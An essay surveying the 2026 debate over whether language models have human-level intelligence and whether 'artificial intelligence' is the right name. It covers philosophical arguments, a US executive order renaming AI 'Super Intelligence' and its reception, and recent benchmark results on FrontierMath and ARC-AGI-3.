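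### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. The group included two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They started from a common definition, quoted on Daily Nous, under which general intelligence belongs to "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They argued that there is no exact threshold, but that people can recognize clear cases. Human beings have general intelligence, for example, while a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates.

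Erika Johnson, who writes for their university, explains that they looked for both breadth (ability in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They arranged the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that nobody asks this much of a person.

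Chen and colleagues rely on treating people and machines alike. When judging other people, they write, we "do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". They use the same principle to answer several objections:

- Language models confidently state things that are false. People also have false memories and biases, and assert them with confidence.
- They have no body. An alien that communicated only by radio would still seem intelligent, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence.
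- They do not set their own goals. The oracle at Delphi, if it always answered correctly, would count as intelligent even though it spoke only when someone asked it a question.
- They have no model of the world. Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
- They need far more examples than a child does. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took a single year.

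The reply about Hawking is weaker than it looks. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that Hawking had a body and pursued goals of his own throughout his life. Daniel Story, another commenter, notices that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuse critics of bias towards humans for mentioning tasks that involve moving about. They could exclude such tasks from their definition, but they would have to explain why steering a bicycle through traffic is not a cognitive task.

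Their reply about the chess master conflicts with Chollet's definition. The two masters are equally good at chess, but by his definition the one who took a year is more intelligent, other things being equal. Ordinary usage seems to support both sides. People call someone clever for picking things up quickly, and they also call a professor clever without asking how long she took to learn her subject.

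*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and concludes that the real problem is the question they asked. The two terms do raise different expectations. "AGI" has for years been the name of a future technology that would transform the economy, so a reader who hears that AGI has arrived may expect much more than a system that does well in exams.

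### Feser's reply

A few days later the philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argued that the definition in *Nature* is circular, because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a definition by tasks cannot distinguish intelligence from an imitation of it. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove that he has found gold, since pyrite is yellow too.

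Feser mainly objects that the definition lists what intelligence produces and leaves out what it is. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but these properties follow from its chemical composition, and heavy water shares them despite having a different composition. Feser holds that people can do mathematics and science because they are intelligent, and that intelligence itself consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

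Chen and colleagues could fix the circularity fairly easily by listing the tasks and dropping the word "cognitive". They could also answer the point about gold by noting that goldsmiths could tell it from pyrite thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers, because gold flattens under a hammer and pyrite shatters. With enough varied tests, effects can expose an imitation. Feser would reply that this explains how to detect gold, not what gold is, and he is right to distinguish the two.

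Defenders of this view need to argue that intelligence has no hidden nature. A mousetrap, for example, has none. It is anything made to catch mice, so a spring-loaded bar and a bucket with a ramp are both mousetraps, although they work differently. Chen and colleagues seem to think of intelligence this way, since they call it "a functional property", one that depends on what a system does and could exist in different materials. If intelligence does have a hidden nature, as gold does, they have described only its outward signs. Feser points out that their definition ignores essences, but this does not show that intelligence has a hidden nature.

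Feser also argues that people already know AI is an imitation, because they know that a computer responds to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. He compares it to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. However good their tricks become, nobody needs to investigate whether they are doing real magic, because their methods are sleight of hand and illusion. But magic excludes ordinary physical means by definition, and the two sides disagree about whether intelligence does. The comparison works only for someone who already accepts that processing symbols by their form cannot amount to grasping their meaning, as Searle had tried to show with his Chinese room.

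One reader asked under Feser's post whether, on his view, there is any task that computers will never be able to do. Feser's argument does not depend on there being one. He writes that more data or better algorithms might remove the errors that reveal programs as simulations, and that the result would only be a more convincing simulation. Because a critic who argues this way does not judge intelligence by performance, a new machine's abilities would not refute him, and he cannot use machines' mistakes as his main evidence.

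*AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* by Vannacci (2026), makes a related objection to treating people and machines alike. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce behaviour, but people built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next fragment of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains everything the models do, so the explanation doesn't need to include understanding. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

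This sets an impossible standard, since every working machine has some mechanism that explains what it does. If neuroscientists fully explained human behaviour in terms of nerve cells, the same reasoning would imply that people understand nothing. "Predicting the next fragment" also describes the purpose of a model's output, and a system might make that prediction by using crude word statistics or by working out the answer. Vannacci concedes that the steps inside a model are hard to retrace.

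### Taking the word back

Defenders of the name complain that people say a task requires intelligence until researchers get a machine to do it, and then decide it never did. Researchers call this the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

In 1950, Turing listed claims that no machine would ever have a sense of humour, learn from experience, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He predicted that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things would not impress the person who had made the claim, because people think any such method, being mechanical, is "really rather base".

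Raising the standard for intelligence is unfair when the only change is that a machine can now do the task, or that people know how it does it. Suppose a critic used to say that good translation takes intelligence, and a program then translates well. If he still praises human translators for their intelligence, he should explain what they do that the program does not, or else his standard is just that the translator must be human.

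It can also be reasonable to withdraw the word "intelligence", since skills that go together in people may not go together in machines. McCarthy's example is repeating back a long string of digits. Children who do this well tend to have other intellectual abilities too, but almost any computer can do it. It would be silly to keep treating the task as a sign of intelligence in computers just because psychologists use it with children.

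Chess is a more serious case. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue proved him wrong, because it became that good and could do nothing else. After it won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he had realized that chess did not require thought. He had a reason to change his mind other than protecting human pride. McCarthy, who wanted machines to be intelligent, made a similar criticism. He wrote that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and compared the contests between them to geneticists racing fruit flies instead of studying them.

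So a critic who withdraws the word "intelligent" after a machine succeeds at a task should be able to explain what that success revealed about the task. Deep Blue showed that a program could play superb chess while being useless at everything else. That explanation does not work for a system that writes computer code, explains a poem and solves olympiad problems. Someone who denies that such a system is intelligent needs another reason, usually that it may produce its answers in the wrong way.

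### The giant table and the thermostat

The classic argument for this is Ned Block's 1981 version of the machine with stored replies that McCarthy and Shannon had imagined. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place within the time limit of a Turing test. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and sends the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines and sends the fourth, and so on until the time is up. The machine passes the test, but it only looks up replies. Block concluded that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside.

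Nobody could build the system in Block's example. With only 26 letters and a space, a judge who types 100 characters can choose among about 10^143 messages, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who used the example against the *Nature* comment in the discussion on Daily Nous, thinks this doesn't matter. He argues that if an unintelligent system could in principle give all the right answers, then intelligence is not the same thing as giving the right answers.

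Block's machine is a particular problem for anyone who answered the physics student example by widening the range of questions. The student fails the next exam, but the machine has a stored reply to every question on it. A judge could even teach the machine a new card game and watch it improve, because the programmers wrote down what a person learning the game would say.

The blog site Science 2.0 discusses a definition of AI as intelligence shown by machines that perceive their surroundings and "act to fulfil a purpose". Thermostats and automatic windscreen wipers meet that definition, so it is too loose to show that "artificial intelligence" is an accurate name for a language model.

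| Definition or test | Block's machine | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | Passes | Fails |
| McCarthy: the computational part of achieving goals | Unclear, because it does so little computation | Intelligent to a very small degree at most |
| Legg and Hutter: weighted success in all environments | High total if the table covers enough environments | Very low total |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Excluded, because people built in all its skill | Excluded, because it learns nothing |
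| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth | Included | Excluded, because it does only one thing |
| Feser: concepts, propositions and logical reasoning | Excluded | Excluded |

The thermostat is a weak objection to performance definitions of intelligence. Most of them exclude it because its abilities are too narrow. McCarthy once argued that a thermostat could be said to have beliefs about whether a room was too hot, but he thought intelligence was a matter of degree in any case.

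Block's machine is harder to deal with. Legg and Hutter can accept that a large enough table would be intelligent, since they do not care what an agent is like inside. That is consistent, but it means they are no longer describing the ordinary sense of the word, because hardly anyone would call a table intelligent. The alternative is to add a condition about how the system gets its results. Legg and Hutter mention the computer scientist David Dowe's proposal that a system must also have a compressed representation of its subject, much shorter than a list of all the answers. A pupil who knows how to multiply has something like this, unlike a list of products. The condition excludes Block's machine without bringing back the medieval standard.

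Large language models probably meet such a condition. GPT-3 has far too few parameters to store a reply to every possible message, so it must compute most replies by some more general method. Maudlin nevertheless thinks language models show how an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. Block called his machine unintelligent because people had written every reply in advance, so Maudlin needs a separate argument for calling language models unintelligent.

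## The view that it is only a name, and attempts to replace it

Many people use "artificial intelligence" to pick out a kind of machine rather than to describe it, much as they use "starfish" for an animal that is not a fish. Some aquariums prefer "sea star", but people who say "starfish" are not mistaken about the animal, because they are only naming it. Similarly, people who treat "artificial intelligence" as a name may think that the machines understand nothing, or that they are intelligent, but they don't see either view as a reason to change the name.

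A name, unlike a description, does not have to be true of a thing, as long as it leads speakers and listeners to the same thing. John Stuart Mill illustrated this in *A System of Logic* (1843) with the English town of Dartmouth, which lies at the mouth of the River Dart. He wrote that the town could keep its name if an earthquake moved the river. Dartmouth College, where McCarthy planned his summer project, is in North America, far from the Dart, and takes its name from an earl of Dartmouth.

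Newell, who had preferred another name in the 1950s, later accepted McCarthy's on similar grounds. He remarked that the name of a scientific field comes to mean whatever its researchers end up doing. "Geometry", for example, comes from the Greek for measuring land, but few people who study it now expect to learn surveying. Simon was also resigned to the name, and suggested in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that it might be easier to clean up the phrase than to get rid of it.

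Willison (2024), in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, made a more practical case for using the term. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had found that someone objected to the term whenever he mentioned AI. He agreed that the systems are not intelligent as people are, and thought "spicy autocomplete" quite a good analogy for many of them. But he argued that people need an agreed name to discuss what the systems can do and what risks they carry. Most people know "AI", whereas he had to explain "large language model" at the start of every article. That term was also becoming less accurate, because the models had begun to handle pictures as well as text.

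Two days later Willison called the post clumsily written and directed readers to a follow-up, *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*. In additions to the original, he explained that he did not object to more exact terms but wanted people to stop interrupting every discussion of AI to complain about the name. He shared the critics' worry that people would trust AI systems with decisions the systems could not make well, but he doubted that refusing to say "AI" would prevent it.

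Willison suggested telling people instead that ChatGPT is "not AGI", which he thought no one could dispute. Two years later, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the best language models did have general intelligence, so his suggestion would now lead to an argument about the term "AGI".

The comparison with starfish has limits. Anyone can see that a starfish is not much like a cod, but few people can inspect a language model, so they may rely more on what its name suggests. A name can also mislead people badly enough to be worth changing. "Inflammable" means "easy to set on fire", but some people took it to mean the opposite, so fire-safety organizations in the United States promoted "flammable" instead.

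"Smartphone" is a closer comparison because it contains a word for a mental quality. Almost nobody argues about whether a phone is really smart, because phones do little that would suggest it. But a language model explains poems and corrects proofs, which people would call intelligent in a human. This makes "intelligence" harder to treat as an empty part of the name, and Feser uses it as a description, as do Chen and colleagues. The view that "artificial intelligence" is only a name works for phrases like "the AI industry" or the title of a university department, but it does not answer someone who claims that a machine is intelligent.

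### Whether submarines swim

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that this claim was not worth discussing either. In a 1984 talk he described the question of whether machines can think as "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Once a naval engineer knows how fast a submarine travels, how deep it dives and how long it can stay down, she has nothing left to discover about whether it swims. English speakers happen not to use "swim" for vessels, but the Russian verb *plavat'* covers both a person swimming and a ship sailing, so Russian speakers can use it for a submarine.

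Dijkstra's comparison of thinking to swimming assumes that someone who knew everything a machine does would have no further question about whether it thinks. Searle would have denied that, because the man in his Chinese room replies as well as a native speaker without understanding a word of Chinese. Dijkstra's remark states one side of the disagreement clearly, but it gives someone on the other side no reason to change his mind.

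Dijkstra also thought that words could do harm. He disliked comparisons between computers and people, and in *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988) he urged programmers to say "error" instead of "bug". The word "bug" suggests that a mistake crept into the program while nobody was looking, when in fact the programmer made it. So a person can think that the question of machine thought is empty and still want to change how people talk about machines.

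### What remains without the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to check whether a dispute is only about words. He began with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James's companions argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James told them that the answer depends on what they mean by "goes round". The man is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in that sense he goes round it. But he is never beside it or behind it, so in another sense he does not. Once the companions agree about all the positions, they have nothing left to disagree about.

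Chalmers's test is to forbid the disputed word and ask the parties to state their disagreement without it. If they can still find a sentence that one accepts and the other rejects, and that sentence was part of the original dispute, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If they cannot, the dispute was probably verbal. The table applies this test to "intelligence".

| Dispute | Without the word "intelligence" | What remains |
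|---|---|---|
| Was Deep Blue intelligent? | It beat Kasparov by examining an enormous number of positions, and it could do nothing else | Nothing, since both sides agree on this |
| Would Block's machine be intelligent? | It would give sensible replies by looking them up | Nothing about the machine |
| Is a large language model intelligent? | Does it grasp what its words mean? How well does it handle problems unlike those in its training? | Both questions |
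| Does the name mislead people? | Do people who hear it expect things that the systems cannot do? | A question about people |
| Should people define intelligence by performance? | If they judged machines only by results, would they come to value one another only for results? | The Vatican's moral worry |

The test shows that McCarthy and some of his critics disagreed less than they thought. But the dispute over language models remains without the word "intelligence", because the critics can restate it with "grasp" or "understand".

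Someone can then run the test again without those words. Some people mean by "understanding" that a system can explain a rule, apply it to new cases and notice when it has gone wrong, all of which researchers can look for. Searle meant something more, which the man in the room would be aware of if he had it. Searle and a defender of the machines might agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a machine has this. Chalmers expected some disputes to end this way. He called a concept "bedrock" if nobody can clear up a disagreement about it in more basic terms, and he thought consciousness was a plausible example.

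Even a purely verbal dispute can have practical consequences. Botanists count tomatoes as fruit and cooks treat them as vegetables, and neither group is wrong. In the 1880s an American tariff applied to imported vegetables but not to fruit, and the importer John Nix sued to recover the duty he had paid on tomatoes. He lost in 1893, when the Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of the tariff. The dispute would still count as verbal under Chalmers's test.

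### Gunkel's answer

The philosopher Gunkel calls naming "a potent exercise of power", not just labelling. In his view, people now ask whether machines think, or whether language models are sentient, because McCarthy chose the word "intelligence". In June 2022, for instance, newspapers widely reported on Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that one of the company's language models had feelings. Gunkel notes that many researchers consider such questions a distraction. He also considers the choice of name political, because McCarthy made it partly to distance himself from Wiener.

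Gunkel would go back to "cybernetics". He borrows Jacques Derrida's distinction between inventing a new word for a concept and reusing an old one, and thinks the new words have not worked well. Nobody has to ask whether a thermostat, the usual example in cybernetics, understands "hot" and "cold". Someone who studies communication and control can describe how a program uses language without deciding whether there is a mind behind it. The word also applies equally to animals and machines, so it does not make human beings the standard for everything else.

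His history is less convincing than his general point. Turing asked whether machines could think in 1950, five years before McCarthy's proposal, so the question cannot have come from the name. Lemoine came to his belief after long conversations with the program, and might well have reached it whatever the field was called. Cyberneticians also talked about minds. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called his 1952 book, one of the best known on the subject, *Design for a Brain*. In everyday English, "cyber" now mostly suggests hacking.

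Gunkel can still be right that a name influences which questions people fund. A young researcher who joins a department of artificial intelligence may well take up different problems from one who joins a department of control engineering, even if the departments own the same computers. That would give people a reason to care who chooses the name.

### The proposed replacements

People have proposed many other names. Each one makes some claim about the systems and leaves something out.

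| Name | What it asserts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computational intelligence | The systems are intelligent, and they work by computing | Any hint that the intelligence is fake |
| Simulated intelligence | The systems only resemble something intelligent | The possibility that a good enough simulation is the real thing |
| Advanced machine intelligence | The systems are intelligent machines, ahead of earlier ones | What they are advanced in comparison with |
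| SALAMI (Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences) | The systems are methods for learning and drawing inferences | What anyone uses them for |
| Applied statistics | The systems work by statistics | What separates them from a weather forecast, and all programs built on logic |

David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel titled their 1998 textbook "Computational Intelligence". They thought "artificial" was confusing, because an artificial pearl is not a real pearl. They also considered "synthetic intelligence", since a synthetic pearl is real but did not grow in the wild. Both names avoid the suggestion that the intelligence is fake, but they don't answer critics who object to the word "intelligence". "Computational intelligence" also already refers to a narrower group of methods, including neural networks and programs that imitate evolution.

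"Simulated intelligence" would suit Feser, who thinks AI is an imitation, but anyone who agreed with Chen and colleagues would concede the argument by using it. Simon noticed another problem when his own group called its work "simulation". Dictionaries also define "simulate" as "pretend", so the word raises the same suspicion of fakery as "artificial".

The computer scientist Yann LeCun prefers "advanced machine intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", because he thinks human intelligence is specialized rather than general. Late in 2025 he left Meta to start a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence. He doubts that language models will reach the level he is aiming for, so his term names a goal, as McCarthy's did in 1955. It could run into the same trouble if companies attach it to whatever they are selling, and the word "advanced" will date quickly.

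Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, proposed "SALAMI" in 2019 to remove what he saw as a bias in the old name. He then asked whether a SALAMI could have emotions, or whether a person could fall in love with one. The questions sound ridiculous, as he intended, but largely because salami is a sausage. Someone could make human thought sound just as absurd by always calling the brain "the meat". McDermott's replacement name, G0034, was fairer because it has no connotations either way. SALAMI's full name also still includes "learning" and "inferences", words that people ordinarily use for things that minds do.

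The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested "applied statistics". Gunkel objects that this term and Quintarelli's "SALAMI" suit machine learning but not the older programs that follow logical rules. The objection seems too harsh on "SALAMI", since a program that proves theorems does draw inferences, but it is a good objection to "applied statistics".

Bérard's "artificial reason" has the opposite problem from "simulated intelligence", because it implies that the machines have an ability that stricter critics say they lack. A name that every side could use without conceding something is hard to find, unless it tells the listener very little. "Large language model" may come closest to a neutral name, but it covers only one kind of system.

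### The United States changes the name

On 19 September 2026, President Trump asked his followers on social media to vote on a new name for AI. He wrote that many people thought the old name was inaccurate and "very ineloquent", and offered "Supreme Intelligence", "Superior Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence". The next day, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?*, he dropped "Supreme", writing that it was losing badly because of its "relationship to the Supreme Court", and started a new vote between the other two.

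Neither of them won. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should say "super intelligence", which had not been one of the choices. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the term at the Security Council the next day. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence".

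The White House has given two reasons for the change. One, from Trump's speech to the United Nations, is that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. On the morning of the order he added that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful." His complaint is about how the word sounds, since something can be powerful and still be artificial in the sense of made by people. An artificial harbour, for example, still shelters ships.

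The other reason is that the old name understates the technology. Trump's order, which Hindustan Times prints in full, claims that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term. A White House fact sheet adds that "artificial intelligence" implies systems "simply imitating or automating human intelligence", whereas the new ones open up "new forms of human creativity". The Dartmouth proposal partly supports this, since it described simulating intelligence. But McCarthy and his colleagues hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence, and their list of topics included creativity and machines that improve themselves. The systems of 2026 far exceed anything built by 1955, but it is much less clear that they exceed what the proposal envisioned.

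Hindustan Times reports that the new name is also meant to improve public opinion of AI, which Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. This motive does not appear in the order. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI, and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

### What the order changes

The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. It also declares that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Agencies do not have to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants. The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that the order does not change any statute, places no obligation on private companies and contains no penalty.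 But the analysis advises companies that deal with the government to consider the wording of their proposals, since an agency might refuse to acknowledge the old terms.

Section 3 gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, under a definition Congress wrote in 2020. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Trump justified the new name by what "frontier systems", the most capable ones, can do, but the definition also covers much less capable programs. The US Air Force's maintenance program, PANDA, almost certainly qualifies, and a program that recommends films probably does too.

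This weakens the White House's claim that the new name is more accurate. "Super intelligence" may fairly describe a system that proves new theorems, but it is an odd name for one that schedules maintenance. The old name had the same fault to a lesser degree, since it also covered systems that recommend films, which few people thought were very intelligent.

The legal meaning may change. The order gave Kratsios, who is also the president's science adviser, 60 days in that role to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of the latest systems. He has to say whether it should modify, expand or replace the old one, and which other laws Congress would need to amend. Only Congress could put a new definition into law. The deadline fell on 28 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate*. Press reports over the next two days mention no proposal,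 but the order does not require one to be published, so Kratsios may have delivered it privately.

### A word that was already taken

Researchers already used "superintelligence", written as one word, for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term widely known with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the president as rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". No system far beyond human ability was known to exist when Trump signed the order. But the statutory definition covers many old programs, so from that evening federal usage applied "super intelligence" to software that had existed for decades.

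"Super intelligence" and "superintelligence" differ only by a space, which a listener cannot hear. If a senator said in a speech that hospitals should use more super intelligence, her audience might think she wanted better software for reading X-rays, or that she wanted to hand patients over to a machine smarter than any human. The confusion could be worse in legislation, since a bill introduced in the same month would ban "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines this partly as AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

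The association may also hurt AI's reputation, which the new name was meant to improve. CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, pointed to a September poll in which 88 per cent of Americans said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. He thought a name suggesting it already was could make matters worse for Trump. No one seems to have tested this by asking similar groups the same questions with each name, which would show the name's effect better than a general poll about fear.

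Litt (2026) raises a different objection in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*. He argues that the way people talk about the technology already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and "far too little on artifice". If he is right, the White House has removed the more useful half of the name, because "artificial" at least reminds people that somebody made the technology and can answer for it.

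### Who uses the new name

Agencies have largely followed the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a notice that it was updating its language, and the Justice Department has a Super Intelligence Task Force. In its survey of AI use by businesses, the Census Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI".

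Between 19 October and 1 November, 13.9 per cent of businesses surveyed said they did not know whether they used the technology, up from 9.6 per cent in the previous round. The share answering "no" fell from 65.8 to 61.9 per cent, while the share answering "yes" barely changed. It is unclear whether the new wording caused the rise in "do not know" answers. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the bureau's files do not show when the wording changed, and the bureau has not explained the rise.

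Outside the agencies, the new name has had much less success. In the month before 29 November, people in all 50 states searched Google for "artificial intelligence" more often than for "super intelligence", Enten told CNN's viewers. "Basically nobody is picking up on this name change," he said, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*. Searches are an imperfect measure, because someone who has heard the new name may still type the old one to find older pages. But if the new name were catching on, it would probably have led in at least one state.

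Politicians in Trump's own party have mostly kept the old name as well. The Washington Post found that only about one in twelve online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new terms, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*. Almost all Republican politicians had adopted "Gulf of America" when Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico. Texas senator Ted Cruz took up that name but still said "AI" on a recent podcast. This may be because people seldom need to mention the Gulf, whereas "AI" comes up in every conversation about the technology and appears in company and product names.

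Foreign governments have no reason to follow the order. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. China's statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Marc Benioff of Salesforce have adopted the new name, while Anthropic and other companies still write "AI", according to Mollman (2026) in the Newsweek report *Fox News’ Brit Hume Rebukes Trump Over Demand to Rename AI*.

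Trump's statements have gone well beyond his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, Trump (2026) complained that Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* never used the new name, which he called "far more accurate", and added, "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" He also criticized the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "artificial", and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission chair, Paul Atkins, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory.

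Brit Hume, the network's chief political analyst, replied that Trump and everyone else were free to call the technology what they liked, and that "no government agency can make any name for it mandatory". Several other conservatives also objected, including the radio host Erick Erickson, who called the new name "Latinx for Republicans", after a gender-neutral word for Latinos that some progressives promoted. Bream kept saying "AI" on her programme that Sunday, and told a guest that "the questions are still the same" whatever people call the technology.

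The SEC has not announced such a rule, and it regulates financial markets, not broadcasters. Charles Gasparino of Fox Business suggested that Trump might have company disclosures in mind. If so, a firm that sells software for scheduling repairs would have to tell investors that its product was super intelligence. The SEC has fined companies for smaller exaggerations.

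## Whether the systems' results show understanding

Changing the name would not settle whether the systems understand anything. Experiments can measure how well language models handle problems unlike those in their training, but people disagree about whether any experiment could show that a model understands what its words mean.

Chen and colleagues judge intelligence by performance, so they have to accept the results of such experiments, good or bad. Feser does not judge it that way, so no score should change his mind. Many critics hold a position between these two. They think understanding is more than producing right answers, but they expect its absence to show in the results eventually. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Bender and three co-authors introduced in 2021, often think this way. As Johnson summarizes their view, the models only recombine patterns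 from their training data and "therefore must fail on truly new problems". The results of 2026 test this prediction.

### Problems the models had not seen

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath Tier 4 for the research institute Epoch AI as a test of research-level mathematics. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 in June 2026. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set. The score is open to suspicion because OpenAI had access to many of the original problems and their solutions. But Epoch withheld some, and the model must have solved nearly all of those too to score that high.

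A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound, so a proof is better evidence. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which proofs are explicit enough for a small program to check every step against the rules of logic and a few axioms. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

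If a Lean proof passes the check, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. People still have to make sure that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims. For example, if a mistake in a definition restricts a theorem to numbers that are both odd and even, anyone could prove almost any claim about all such numbers, because none exist.

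The check shows nothing directly about understanding. The checking program traces a conclusion back to first principles, which is roughly what Aquinas thought people do when they judge one, yet nobody thinks the program sees that the principles are true. Finding a proof is more impressive. If a proof has fifty steps and each step could go ten ways, there are 10^50 sequences to try, so a system needs a way to tell which steps are promising. If a colleague could do that, mathematicians would call it insight. An interviewee in Nautilus credits recent solutions of 50-year-old problems to language models connected to symbolic systems, which follow rules of logic step by step, and not to language models alone. Someone who judges by performance can credit the combined system.

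ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how a system copes with something new. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, built it from turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try things out, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for the same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

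The scores differ because the two set-ups keep different information between moves. Before acting, a model like Astra can produce long private reasoning. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other set-up uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it grows long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in this second set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard set-up with the most reasoning. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from keeping a better record of the game rather than from more reasoning about each move.

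A person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so the conditions behind Astra's higher score, 99.9 per cent, are arguably closer to a human player's. Its lower score, 62.7 per cent, is better for comparing different companies' models. Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the standard set-up. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which came from the same set-up.

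Low scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's results had puzzled it, because it credits the same model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once the two settings let it keep its reasoning and condense its record. Anyone who took the first result as proof that Sol could not understand the game would have underestimated what it could do.

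Astra was also quick to learn. In OpenAI's set-up it needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead here. The result still does not meet Chollet's definition, which takes account of what a system knew beforehand, because counting moves leaves out Astra's training. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

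The results count heavily against the prediction that language models must fail on truly new problems. A critic may be right that the games and the mathematics were not new enough, but should then say, before further tests, what would count as new enough.

### Where the abilities come apart

Unlike a game, research has no fixed goal that ends it, and agents have done much worse at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so an agent could not have found the answers online or encountered them in training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data expected. Kirgis and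 colleagues gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' own authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

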